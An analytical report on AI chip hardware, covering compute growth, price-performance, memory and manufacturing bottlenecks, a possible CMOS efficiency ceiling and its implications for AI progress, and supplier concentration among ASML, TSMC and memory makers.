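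### Bringing memory to the logic

As arithmetic becomes more efficient, moving data between memory and logic takes a larger share of the energy. Ho and colleagues estimate that reading one bit from external memory takes about 5 picojoules, so reading a 4-bit number takes 20. That is the same energy as 300 to 400 FP4 operations on Rubin, and it would equal about 94,000 at the CMOS limit. Their estimate of the limit counts only the wires in the arithmetic units, so a chip could approach it only if it used each number tens of thousands of times after fetching it, or if reading from memory took much less energy.

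Stacking memory directly on the logic shortens the wires between them. Charging one centimetre of wire at 0.7 volts takes about 1 picojoule, while a vertical connection 10 micrometres long would take about a thousandth of that if it had the same capacitance per length. High-bandwidth memory already consists of stacked chips, but the stack sits beside the processor and is linked to it by a limited number of connections.

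Engineers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT have developed a chip with stacked layers of memory and logic. SkyWater Technology, a commercial chip factory, made it in a continuous process cool enough not to damage the layers below. According to Penn Engineering's *Scientists and U.S. Foundry Achieve 3D Chip Breakthrough to Accelerate AI* (2025), the chip outperformed comparable flat chips by about a factor of four in early hardware tests, and simulated versions with more layers did so by up to a factor of twelve on AI workloads. The team also sees a realistic path to improvements of 100 to 1,000 times in energy-delay product, which is the energy a task uses multiplied by the time it takes. If energy and time improved equally, that would mean 10 to 32 times less energy. SkyWater's processes are far behind the leading edge, so outperforming a comparable flat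 chip is much easier than outperforming an H100.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa propose a chip that avoids external memory by storing one small model's weights, and the data of every conversation, on the chip itself. They calculate that running Qwen3-1.7B on it would take 3.4 times the energy of the arithmetic alone, compared with at least 391 times on the B300. Nobody has manufactured the chip, so its figure comes from a simulation, whereas the B300's was measured. On-chip memory also limits capacity. With the model unchanged, a chip of up to 575 square millimetres has room for only one conversation of 16,000 tokens. The largest AI models have hundreds of times as many weights, so they would need hundreds of such chips, and data would again have to travel long distances between them.

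## How much of AI's compute growth comes from better chips

AI companies get more compute by buying better chips and more chips. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies first bought the H100 in large numbers. Better chips account for somewhat less than half of the recent growth, though their share changes a lot from year to year.

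### Dollars and price-performance

The computing power sold in a year equals the money spent multiplied by price-performance, the operations per second that a dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance rose by 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. If total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, spending must grow about 1.7-fold (2.5/1.49). Natural logarithms turn the product of these two factors into a sum, so each factor's share of the growth can be calculated. Better price-performance supplies about 44 percent, since the logarithm of 1.49 is 0.40 and that of 2.5 is 0.92.

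The 90 percent confidence interval for the 49 percent figure runs from 36 to 66 percent, so better chips account for between 34 and 55 percent of compute growth. In spring 2026 Epoch AI's figure was still 37 percent a year, which gives a share of about a third and spending growth of 1.8-fold. Epoch AI's older method used the release prices of leading data-centre chips plus their share of the server's cost. Its new method averages over all the chips that companies bought in each quarter, at roughly the prices they paid.

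Better chips account for a slightly larger share of the growth when we count chips instead of dollars. Performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. For computing power to grow 2.5-fold a year, companies must also buy about 1.6 times as many chips each year, so each factor supplies half of the growth. But newer chips cost more. NVIDIA's GB300, the chip on which companies spent the most at the end of 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016. The GB300 is roughly 200 times as fast, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computing power.

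Better chips have contributed a smaller share to the largest systems, because their owners have raised spending even faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* uses data on over 500 machines. According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, the leading machines became 2.5 times as fast each year while their hardware costs doubled. Price-performance therefore rose by about 25 percent a year, which accounts for a quarter of the growth in speed. For training frontier language models, Epoch AI's dashboard shows compute growing fivefold a year and costs growing 3.5-fold, which leaves about a fifth of the growth to cheaper compute.

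### An uneven record

Performance per dollar rises in jumps, when buyers switch to a new generation of chips. The table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of spending and performance per dollar, in constant 2025 dollars.

| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $39 billion to $120 billion (3.1-fold) | $120 billion to $196 billion (1.6-fold) |
| Price-performance | 1.23-fold | 1.91-fold |
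| Computing power sold | 3.8-fold | 3.1-fold |
| Share from price-performance | 15% | 57% |

In 2024 companies mostly bought more H100s. In 2025 they shifted their spending to Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation that includes the B200 and GB300, and price-performance nearly doubled. The next jump should come with Rubin, but NVIDIA had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the lull between generations.

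The 3.1-fold growth in 2025 is higher than another Epoch AI estimate, in which newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold that year. The units probably explain most of the difference. The price-performance data counts bit-operations (operations multiplied by the number of bits in each), so it fully counts the GB300's fast FP4 circuits. The other estimate counts H100-equivalents, which compare chips by their 8-bit speed. The 2.5-fold trend also seems to use H100-equivalents, so the 44 percent share above is probably a little too high.

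### The seller's margin

Price-performance also depends on the seller's profit margin. If NVIDIA cut its prices by 30 percent, price-performance would rise by 43 percent without any change to the chips. Google and Amazon have mostly used their own chips or rented them out, so Epoch AI prices those chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, which raises their measured price-performance. Google's TPU v6e delivers 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, compared with an average of 1.4 × 10¹² for all chips sold at the end of 2025, but an outside buyer would probably have paid much more for it.

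Component costs give a rough idea of how much the margin matters. The four largest American designers (NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and AMD) spent about $22 billion on components for AI chips in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is about a fifth of what buyers spent on AI chips in 2024 and a little over a quarter in 2025. Computing power per dollar of components therefore rose only about 1.3-fold in 2025, while computing power per dollar of chip price rose 1.9-fold. This suggests that more than half of that year's gain in computing power per dollar of price came from buyers getting more components for their money. The estimate is rough because the totals cover slightly different chips and quarters, and component prices include the suppliers' own margins.

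### Where the gain per chip comes from

The speed of AI chips in 16-bit arithmetic on standard circuits has risen by 36 percent a year, and Epoch AI finds a similar trend at 32 bits. This growth comes from more transistors, better manufacturing and better design. These figures exclude gains from tensor cores, the specialised matrix-multiplication circuits that NVIDIA put alongside its standard FP32 and FP64 units, and from the shorter number formats that run on them.

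Tensor cores with 8-bit numbers are on average about 13 times as fast as ordinary FP32 circuits, and Epoch AI attributes about half of the total gain since 2016 to tensor cores and shorter formats. Nine years of growth at 36 percent a year gives another factor of 16. Multiplied together, the two factors give a gain of about 200, and each accounts for almost half of it on a logarithmic scale.

How the factor of 13 divides between number formats and specialised circuits depends on a convention. Epoch AI uses the rule of thumb that halving the number of bits doubles the speed. By that rule, going from 32 bits to 8 accounts for a factor of 4, and specialised circuits account for the remaining factor of about 3.

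| Cause | Gain, about 2016 to 2025 | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| More and faster transistors | 16-fold | 52% |
| Shorter formats (32 to 8 bits) | 4-fold | 26% |
| Specialised matrix circuits | 3-fold | 22% |

Dally attributes a factor of 16 in NVIDIA's thousandfold gain to the same change of format, which matches the square rule. Smaller multipliers leave room for more of them, and a designer can count the extra ones under either heading. The specialised circuits also save space in other ways. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) lists matrix multiplication instructions, data compression, and the removal of surplus buffers in NVIDIA's A100.

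Individual chips can differ greatly from the average. The same 2023 report puts the H100's 8-bit speed at about 30 times its FP32 speed, while the later analysis gives 59. The larger figure appears to include the doubling from sparsity.

The contributions of smaller transistors and larger chips are harder to separate. Epoch AI's 2022 formula for GPU performance gives growth of 34 percent a year at the rates at which core counts and process sizes changed in its data. In the formula, extra cores account for four-fifths of that growth and smaller process sizes for one-fifth. But smaller transistors also made room for many of the extra cores, so they contributed more than one-fifth.

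The H100 and the B200 are both labeled 4 nm. The B200 performs 2.2 times as many FP16 operations per second, almost entirely because it has more silicon. The GB300 performs no more FP16 operations per second than its predecessor, the GB200, but it scores a third higher on Epoch AI's measure of price-performance, probably because of its faster FP4 circuits. Smaller transistors therefore contributed very little to the 2025 jump in price-performance.

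Some of these sources of growth will not last. Epoch AI thinks AI developers had captured most of the easy gains from shorter formats by 2025 and that there is little or no room to go below 4 bits. Dally is more optimistic. Joining more chips in one package raises its speed, but each added chip costs money and uses power, so this alone does little to increase operations per dollar.

### When memory holds back the arithmetic

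An accelerator reaches its peak speed only if the numbers it needs are always ready. Most of them are stored in high-bandwidth memory beside the logic, which the chip can read only at a limited rate. The H100 can read 3.3 × 10¹² bytes per second and perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FP8 operations per second, so it has to perform 600 operations for every byte it reads to reach its peak speed.

Running a language model often requires far fewer operations per byte read from memory than the chip can perform. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, which fit in the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. To produce one token for one user, the chip reads every weight once and does one multiplication and one addition with it. Reading takes 21 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time. Doubling the number of units would not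 make the answer noticeably faster.

The usual remedy is to serve many users at once, so that the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. In this example, the chip would need about 300 simultaneous conversations to run at full speed. But it must also store data about the earlier tokens of each conversation and read that data again for every new token. If the data takes 2 gigabytes per conversation, the 10 gigabytes left after the weights hold only five conversations, and the chip runs at about 1.5 percent of its peak speed. Training is less affected, because the chip processes many tokens together and uses each weight for all of them.

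Memory bandwidth has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed, a problem engineers call the memory wall. Epoch AI's 2023 report found that the speed of AI chips doubled every 2.3 years and their memory bandwidth every 4.1 years. At those rates, arithmetic becomes about 20 times as fast in ten years while memory bandwidth grows about 5 times, so each operation has roughly a quarter as much bandwidth. Splitting a model across several chips adds memory and bandwidth, but the chips then have to exchange data. NVIDIA's links between H100s carry 900 gigabytes per second, seven times as much as a standard connection but only about a quarter of what each chip can read from its own memory.

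AI agents need a lot of memory. The benchmark described in SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* imitates a coding agent with a long context and many turns, so each conversation involves a lot of stored data. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The index used to measure agent capacity includes memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic.

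The gap means that recent chips have improved more for agents than their operations per second suggest. NVIDIA's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, compared with 141 on the H200, an H100 with more memory. In the example above, the H200 would have room for 35 conversations and the B300 for 109. Once the weights fit, all additional memory goes to conversations, so capacity can grow much faster than memory does. (How fast the chip could serve them all would still depend on its bandwidth.)

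For agents, better hardware therefore accounts for more of the growth. If spending rose 1.7-fold in that year, capacity per dollar rose 2.7-fold, which is about two-thirds of the 4.6-fold growth on a logarithmic scale. But the 4.6-fold figure is an estimate from chip sales and specifications. Nobody has counted the tokens agents used, and the figure does not mean agents became more capable.

### What has limited the number of chips

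Buyers have wanted more AI chips than the industry could make. An accelerator needs logic chips, high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging to join them. CoWoS, TSMC's version of this packaging, places the logic and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon whose dense wiring connects them. Whichever of the three is scarcest limits how many accelerators can be made, and which one is scarcest has changed over time.

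Packaging was the first bottleneck. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four big American designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (May 2026). TSMC expanded during 2025, and their share fell to roughly 80 to 85 percent.

Two months earlier, in March, Epoch AI had published a figure of over 90 percent for 2025. The two figures are compatible. The March estimate covers the packaging used in chips produced in 2025. Designers need that packaging about eight weeks before shipment, so the estimate's period starts in November 2024, when capacity was tightest. If capacity grew steadily between the year-end figures Epoch AI uses, the supply in this earlier period was about 9 percent smaller than in the calendar year. The March estimate also includes chips and parts that NVIDIA and AMD were holding in stock. The May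 figure of 80 to 85 percent covers only the months after the shortage had eased.

Memory became the main bottleneck in 2025. AI chip designers moved to chips that need much more of it, such as the B300 and Google's TPU v7, and by the second half of the year they used nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory. Chinese buyers had been large customers until new American export controls cut them off. Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks in December 2024. Memory's share of component costs rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three suppliers, and for the EUV machines to equip them.

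Logic was easier to get because the four designers' AI chips used only about 11 percent of leading-edge wafers (3 nm to 5 nm processes) in 2024 and 2025. The rest went to phones, computers and networking equipment, and AI companies could outbid the makers of those products. Logic is only about 13 percent of an accelerator's component costs, and components are about a quarter of its price, so logic makes up 3 or 4 percent of what a buyer pays. If wafer prices doubled, a designer could cover the increase by raising the accelerator's price 3 or 4 percent.

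That room is running out. In 2026 NVIDIA's Rubin, Google's newest TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X are all moving to TSMC's 3 nm family. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* cites SemiAnalysis estimates that AI accounts for just under 60 percent of that family's output this year and will take a projected 86 percent in 2027. The 11 percent figure also includes the 5 nm family, so comparing it with these percentages overstates the rise in AI's share of all advanced wafers.

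TSMC was slow to expand. Its capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025, more than two years after the AI boom began, and SemiAnalysis expects TSMC to fall short of demand for at least two more years. Phone makers are giving up wafers, partly because expensive memory has weakened their sales. A quarter of the 3 nm wafers used for smartphones would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. Those GPUs would equal about 2.8 million H100s in FP16 speed, more than the 2 million H100-equivalents that Google's TPU supplier Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026.

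AI can take only so many wafers from phones. Raising its share of a fixed supply from 60 to 86 percent gives it 1.4 times as many wafers, but taking the rest adds only another 16 percent. After that, the total computing power of new AI chips can grow only as fast as factories add capacity, unless designers get more chips or more operations out of each wafer. Denser transistors would then be worth far more to AI companies than logic's 3 or 4 percent share of the price suggests.

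## What a hardware ceiling would do to the pace of AI progress

The CMOS efficiency limit is the hardware ceiling that matters most for AI over the next decade or two. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit is about 200 times the H100's efficiency, but less generous assumptions give 3 to 30 times. Some people conclude that AI progress will slow as chips approach the limit. Others expect AI systems to take over chip research and reach it much sooner. Both could be right, because faster chip research would also bring the slowdown sooner.

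### The case for a slowdown

The argument for a slowdown has four premises:

1. An AI model's capability depends on the compute that goes into it.
2. Compute depends on how efficient chips are and how much developers spend on them.
3. Chip efficiency will level off.
4. Spending cannot outgrow the economy for ever.

If all four hold, compute will eventually stop growing quickly, and capability with it.

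The link between compute and capability is well established for a fixed algorithm, but algorithms improve. Researchers therefore often use effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. *GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, draws on three studies in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8 to 16 months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the gain from better training algorithms at about threefold a year, and the gain from post-training enhancements, such as teaching a finished model to use tools, at another threefold, though the second figure comes from an informal estimate by Anthropic.

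Combining these figures with Epoch AI's estimates for frontier training runs (compute growing fivefold a year, costs 3.5-fold) gives a rough breakdown:

| Source of growth in effective compute | Growth per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Higher spending | 3.5-fold | 33% |
| Better training algorithms | 3-fold | 29% |
| Post-training enhancements | 3-fold | 29% |
| Cheaper compute, mostly from better chips | 1.4-fold | 9% |
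| Together | 45-fold | 100% |

If chips stopped improving tomorrow and nothing else changed, effective compute would still grow about 31-fold a year. Without the informal post-training figure, cheaper compute's share of the growth in effective compute rises to 13 percent, which is still small.

The total efficiency gain left in today's kind of chip is also modest by the standards of recent AI progress. According to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), recent jumps in capability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 have each taken about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. A 200-fold gain in efficiency is a little over three-quarters of such a jump on a logarithmic scale.

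Chip efficiency will level off, but that alone would barely slow AI progress. The effect would be much larger if software improvements and spending growth were also nearing their limits.

### How much room each source has

Davidson and colleagues estimated how far each source of effective compute could grow before reaching a physical limit. The evidence is much better for some sources than for others.

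| Source | Room, in orders of magnitude | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips of today's kind | 2 | Calculated: Ho and colleagues' 200-fold estimate |
| Chips near Landauer's limit (includes the 2 above) | 6 | Calculated, except for a guessed 10 erased bits per operation |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | 5 | Partly calculated, partly a guess |
| More chips, with all the sun's energy | 9 more | Calculated |
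| Better software | 13 | Mostly a guess |

Davidson and colleagues base their estimate for chip production on energy. Data centres used 1 to 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for 10 to 20 percent of that, so AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent. They guess that this share could rise 100-fold, and estimate that solar power on Earth could raise total energy capture about 3,000-fold. Multiplying the two gives 300,000, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, which they round down to 5. The calculation does not cover how long this would take or who would pay for it.

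Davidson and colleagues base the software figure on the human brain. They estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. They assume that training a future GPT-6 would take 10²⁹, supposing that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If that model were about as capable as a person, software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude, since the brain already learns that efficiently. They then add 4 to 12 more because people spend little of their lives in focused study and because evolution probably did not find the best learning algorithm. The midpoint of that range, 8, brings the total to 13.

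Both the 5 and the 8 are weak estimates. The 10²⁴ figure comes from assuming that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for thirty years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the brain's speed at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. They think a neuron does about a thousand times as much computing as usually estimated, and that it computes about 100 times a second whether or not it fires. Thirty years at that speed is about 10³⁰ operations. A model trained with 10²⁹ operations would then already learn more efficiently than a person, and the room for better software would drop from 13 orders of magnitude to about 7.

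GATE's default cap on software improvement is far lower, at 10⁴ in its table of settings and 10⁵ in its text, though users can choose anything from 50 to 10⁸. Epoch AI based the default on three rough arguments. A theoretical minimum for recognising images suggests 10 orders of magnitude of room, a comparison with the brain suggests 12, and the assumption that progress since 2014 will repeat once suggests 4. The default is close to the lowest of these. The two groups' estimates for software therefore differ by eight or nine orders of magnitude, which is more than the distance between today's chips and Landauer's limit. If training algorithms improved threefold a year, they would use up 4 orders of magnitude in about eight years and 13 in about 27.

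### Whether software can replace the gains from chips

If chips stopped improving, software progress would have to speed up by only about 16 percent to compensate, counting both kinds of software gain in the first table. AI systems might provide that speedup. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

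Having a new idea is harder than leading a piece of work, though. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, reported that two models had failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2 percent, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the method.

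These results suggest that AI so far helps more with engineering than with invention. Help with engineering alone might be enough for a 16 percent speed-up. But researchers test new algorithms by running experiments that use compute, so a long stall in hardware would probably slow software progress too. Software could plausibly make up for the lost hardware progress for a few years. Whether it could do so for decades depends on which guess about the software ceiling is right.

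### How GATE slows growth near a ceiling

GATE does not let chips improve at full speed until they hit a wall. Its growth formula for H, the number of operations per year that a dollar of hardware buys, is

growth rate of H = g × (log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H₀)

where g is the rate at which research would improve chips if no limit existed, H₀ is the starting value and H_max is the ceiling. The fraction is the share of the distance still to go, on a logarithmic scale. Chips that have covered half the distance therefore improve at half the speed.

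GATE starts with g at 27.5 percent a year. If g stayed there, chips would improve as follows:

| Ceiling | Gain after 10 years | Gain after 20 years | Growth rate in year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16-fold | 245-fold | 27.5% |
| 100,000 times today's level (GATE's default) | 12-fold | 79-fold | 17% |
| 200 times today's level | 8.5-fold | 31-fold | 10% |

With the nearer ceiling, buyers lose about half of the first decade's gain and seven-eighths of the gain over two decades. The model assumes a smooth taper because that makes it easy to solve. Real progress could instead stay fast until designers ran out of a particular trick, then slow abruptly.

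GATE's default ceiling is much higher than 200-fold because it measures operations per dollar and counts only the cost of electricity. Four changes raise today's 10¹⁸ operations per year per dollar to the ceiling of 10²³. Chips become so cheap that buyers pay only for power (a factor of about 5), electricity falls from 10 cents to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour (a factor of 10), chips reach the CMOS efficiency limit (about 200), and operations are counted in FP4 instead of FP16 (16). The product is about 160,000, which GATE rounds down to 100,000. The lowest ceiling GATE allows is 1,000 times today's level, so a user who doubts that chips and power will get that cheap cannot enter 200.

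### Spending, electricity and new factories

Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, and spending has been growing about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach 1 percent of world economic output (about $110 trillion, according to GATE) in late 2028 and 10 percent in early 2033. Spending growth almost certainly has to slow before then, unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster, the possibility GATE studies. Once spending grows no faster than the economy, better chips become nearly the only source of additional computing power, so a hardware ceiling would slow AI progress most in the 2030s.

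Electricity imposes a similar deadline, which depends directly on chip efficiency. Suppose AI starts at 0.1 to 0.3 percent of world electricity use, the starting range used by Davidson and colleagues, and its computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. With no improvement in operations per joule, AI would use 10 percent of the world's electricity in four to five years. If efficiency rose 40 percent a year, its recent pace, that would take six to eight years.

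If chips stop improving, the industry can still build more of them, but only slowly. SemiWiki quotes TSMC's C.C. Wei saying that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production. On that schedule, factories that TSMC begins in late 2026 will reach full production between late 2029 and late 2031. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, TSMC raised its capital budget for the year to between $60 billion and $64 billion, announced another $100 billion for Arizona and said it was building 13 leading-edge and packaging factories in Taiwan. Its finance chief said that capital spending would be much higher over the next three years than over the past three, and that he foresaw no bottleneck in the supply of tools.

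GATE represents these delays as a price that rises steeply with speed. At its default settings, adding 20 percent to the world's stock of compute within a year costs about 1.8 times the normal price, adding 50 percent costs 3.75 times, and doubling the stock costs 10 times. Prices did not rise this way in 2025, when buyers acquired more than twice as much computing power as in the previous two years combined and each dollar bought nearly twice as much as the year before. One likely reason is that AI companies could take wafers from phones and other products, which they cannot do for much longer. GATE's penalty may therefore be more accurate for the next few years than it has been recently.

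Computing power would keep growing for a while even if chips stopped improving and annual purchases stopped growing. GATE assumes that 30 percent of the existing stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, so constant purchases would eventually sustain a stock equal to about 3.3 years of purchases. After years of 2.5-fold annual growth, the present stock equals only about 0.8 years of purchases at the current rate, so it could still grow about fourfold. Owners would also have less reason to scrap old chips if new ones were no better, which would raise the final stock further.

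The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by over 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, considers three paths to 2030 plausible. Progress could slow or plateau, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate sharply if AI begins to speed up AI research. The report gives shortages of data and energy as examples of what might cause a plateau. That seems right for the period to 2030, since transistor physics is unlikely to be the first constraint developers hit.

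### The case for reaching the limits sooner

A different argument starts from the fact that designing chips is intellectual work. Davidson and colleagues describe a chip technology feedback loop in which AI systems take over the research that NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML do now, and improve chips without the need for more factories. Developers then use the better chips to train better AI models and run more copies of them, and this larger AI workforce improves chips again.

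Davidson and colleagues give this loop about a 65 percent chance of accelerating by itself, and about 75 percent when combined with a similar loop in software. These estimates exclude regulation, war and other human obstacles. The loop accelerates only if each doubling of research effort produces more than one doubling of chip performance per dollar. The researchers report that each doubling of effort has historically produced about five doublings of performance per dollar.

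Chip research has needed more and more researchers, but the number of transistors per chip has grown much faster than the number of researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) showed that sustaining Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Many people cite this as proof that chip research is running out of ideas, but the number of transistors per chip doubled more than twenty times over the same period. An 18-fold rise in researchers is a little over four doublings, so each doubling of research effort came with about five doublings of transistors per chip.

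Whether AI researchers would make progress accelerate depends on whether research input is measured in researchers or money. In GATE, adding money has about a third as strong an effect as adding researchers. Suppose AI does all the research and its workforce grows in proportion to chip performance per dollar. With GATE's setting for researchers, its equations imply that progress keeps accelerating until chips are within a factor of about 22 of their ceiling. If the ceiling is 200 times today's level, the acceleration ends after the first ninefold improvement. With GATE's setting for money, progress never accelerates, even with the default ceiling of 100,000 times today's level.

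### Five to seven years per node

Wei told investors in July 2026 that developing a technology such as A14, building the capacity and ramping it up "now takes five to seven years". Davidson and colleagues count the delay in the chip technology loop in months, because a new design can go into production on an existing process within weeks and most of the delay comes from making enough chips to replace the old stock. They acknowledge that ASML's work on new machines takes much longer, but expect the fast parts of the loop to come first.

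A new node needs a factory, which by Wei's figures takes three to five years to build and ramp up. If AI cut the research time before that to zero, a node would take three to five years instead of five to seven. Work on successive nodes overlaps, so a long lead time does not by itself slow the pace of one new node every two to three years, but it does delay the benefit of AI's help. On the current schedule, research that starts in 2027 reaches volume production between 2032 and 2034, so AI can do little to affect the nodes that TSMC plans to introduce before 2030.

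Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a mathematical reason why the delay matters so much. He defines a number, R, that compares how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how much harder the next improvement becomes. When R is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. However fast the research goes, the growth rate cannot exceed the logarithm of R divided by the length of the cycle. If R is 2, an advantage can double at most once per cycle, which means every six years for a new node and every three months for a training run. In the model, R also falls towards zero as a technology nears its limit. The model contains no data, so it shows only what follows if R has a given value.

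AI has so far contributed to chips mainly through design, where cycles are short. Google has used a program called AlphaChip to arrange parts of its TPUs since 2020, although Markov and others dispute that it beats conventional software. In 2025 Google DeepMind said its coding agent AlphaEvolve had found unneeded bits in a multiplication circuit for a future TPU. NVIDIA reported in 2022 that an AI system had designed an adder 25 percent smaller than one made by standard tools, at the same speed, and that the H100's generation of chips contained nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits. If each circuit has about 5,000 transistors, together they contain less than a tenth of a percent of the H100's transistors.

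Most of the recent gains in AI chips came from design, so AI has a real opportunity to contribute there, but designers can hardly repeat the largest of those gains. Similarly, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that in manufacturing, even superhuman chip researchers could not change the 60-millivolt limit on how sharply a transistor turns off.

At the recent pace, chips would reach the 200-fold ceiling in about 2038. If AI doubled the speed of chip research from the start of 2027, chips would reach the same ceiling in about 2033.

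### How the sceptics' forecasts have done

In a 2023 contest entry, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 0.4 percent chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Sanders had studied alternatives to the transistor for his doctorate and worked at OpenAI. Hardware was a large part of their case. A machine that matched their estimate of the brain's computing power would need about a million H100s and $100,000 of electricity an hour. Competing with human workers would require an improvement of at least five orders of magnitude, and they expected chips to supply at most two.

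One forecast extrapolates a 27 percent yearly rise in performance per dollar to a gain of about 38-fold in 15 years, with a range of 10-fold to 100-fold. The forecast gives a 48 percent chance of at least a hundredfold gain within 20 years.

So far, performance per dollar has grown faster than that trend of 27 percent a year. Epoch AI estimates that it rose about 2.3-fold from 2023 to 2025, compared with 1.6-fold on the trend. The recent rate of 49 percent a year would produce a gain of about 400-fold over 15 years, but it probably won't last, because much of the 2025 jump had causes that cannot recur indefinitely. Energy efficiency has been closer to what a pessimist would expect, rising only 5 to 12 percent a year in FP16 from the H100 to Rubin.

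Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that chipmakers' plans sometimes slip but never turn out better than announced. They listed a density gain of just over 10 percent for TSMC's N2, but TSMC now gives over 15 percent. Despite this small miss, their hardware forecast has held up fairly well.

The weaker part of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's case is their estimate of how much compute capable AI needs. By early 2025 the best models outscored PhD-level experts on a set of difficult science questions, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Such models run on one or a few servers of eight accelerators, and a server of eight H100s performs about 10¹⁶ FP16 operations per second, at least 10,000 times fewer than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attribute to a brain. Answering exam questions requires far less than doing every job. But they wrote that if cheap AGI arrived by 2043, it would almost certainly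 be because it needed far less compute than a brain, and the evidence since then points in that direction.

Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress*, also from 2023, contains a more pessimistic scenario that has already failed. It noted that memory bandwidth had grown only 30-fold in 20 years, while arithmetic speed had grown 90,000-fold. If developers did not let the time spent moving data more than double, it calculated, the compute in a training run could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. "That world looks like getting GPT-5 in 2040," the article said. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year, or threefold about every eight months.

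Asterisk's figure for memory growth, thirtyfold in 20 years, was sound. It works out to 18.5 percent a year, almost exactly the rate Epoch AI later found for the bandwidth of AI chips. Asterisk's mistake was to treat a training run as if all its data passed through one memory system. Each accelerator has its own memory, so a developer who buys ten times as many chips also gets ten times the total bandwidth, as long as the links between chips keep up.

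## Why so few companies make the most advanced chips

AI developers can buy ten times as many chips only if chipmakers build the factories to make them, and hardly any company can build a leading-edge factory. TSMC makes most of the world's leading-edge logic chips, and it depends on machines that only ASML sells.

### Market shares at each layer

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each supplier's share and adding the squares. Dividing 1 by the total gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would make the market just as concentrated. The result is 2 for two equal suppliers and a little over 1 for one giant with several small rivals.

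| Layer | Largest suppliers | Period | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML 100% | 2026 | 1 |
| All lithography | ASML 94% | 2025 | 1.1 |
| Contract chipmaking, all nodes | TSMC 75%, Samsung 6.4%, SMIC 5% | Third quarter of 2026 | 1.7 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Second quarter of 2026 | 2.6 |

The 94 percent figure is JPMorgan's estimate, according to The Business Times. Nikon, Canon and some Chinese companies sell machines that use longer wavelengths, but ASML has been the only seller of EUV scanners since the late 2010s.

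Foundries make chips that other companies design. The research firm Counterpoint put TSMC's share of foundry revenue at 75 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72 percent a year earlier, according to Lahiri's *What Is Going On with Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?* (2026). Another firm, TrendForce, found that TSMC's share rose from 64.4 percent in 2024 to 69.9 percent in 2025, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). Samsung, in second place, saw its share fall from 12.4 percent in early 2023 to 5.9 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *中芯進逼三星搶當晶圓二哥 全球排名恐將洗牌* (2026).

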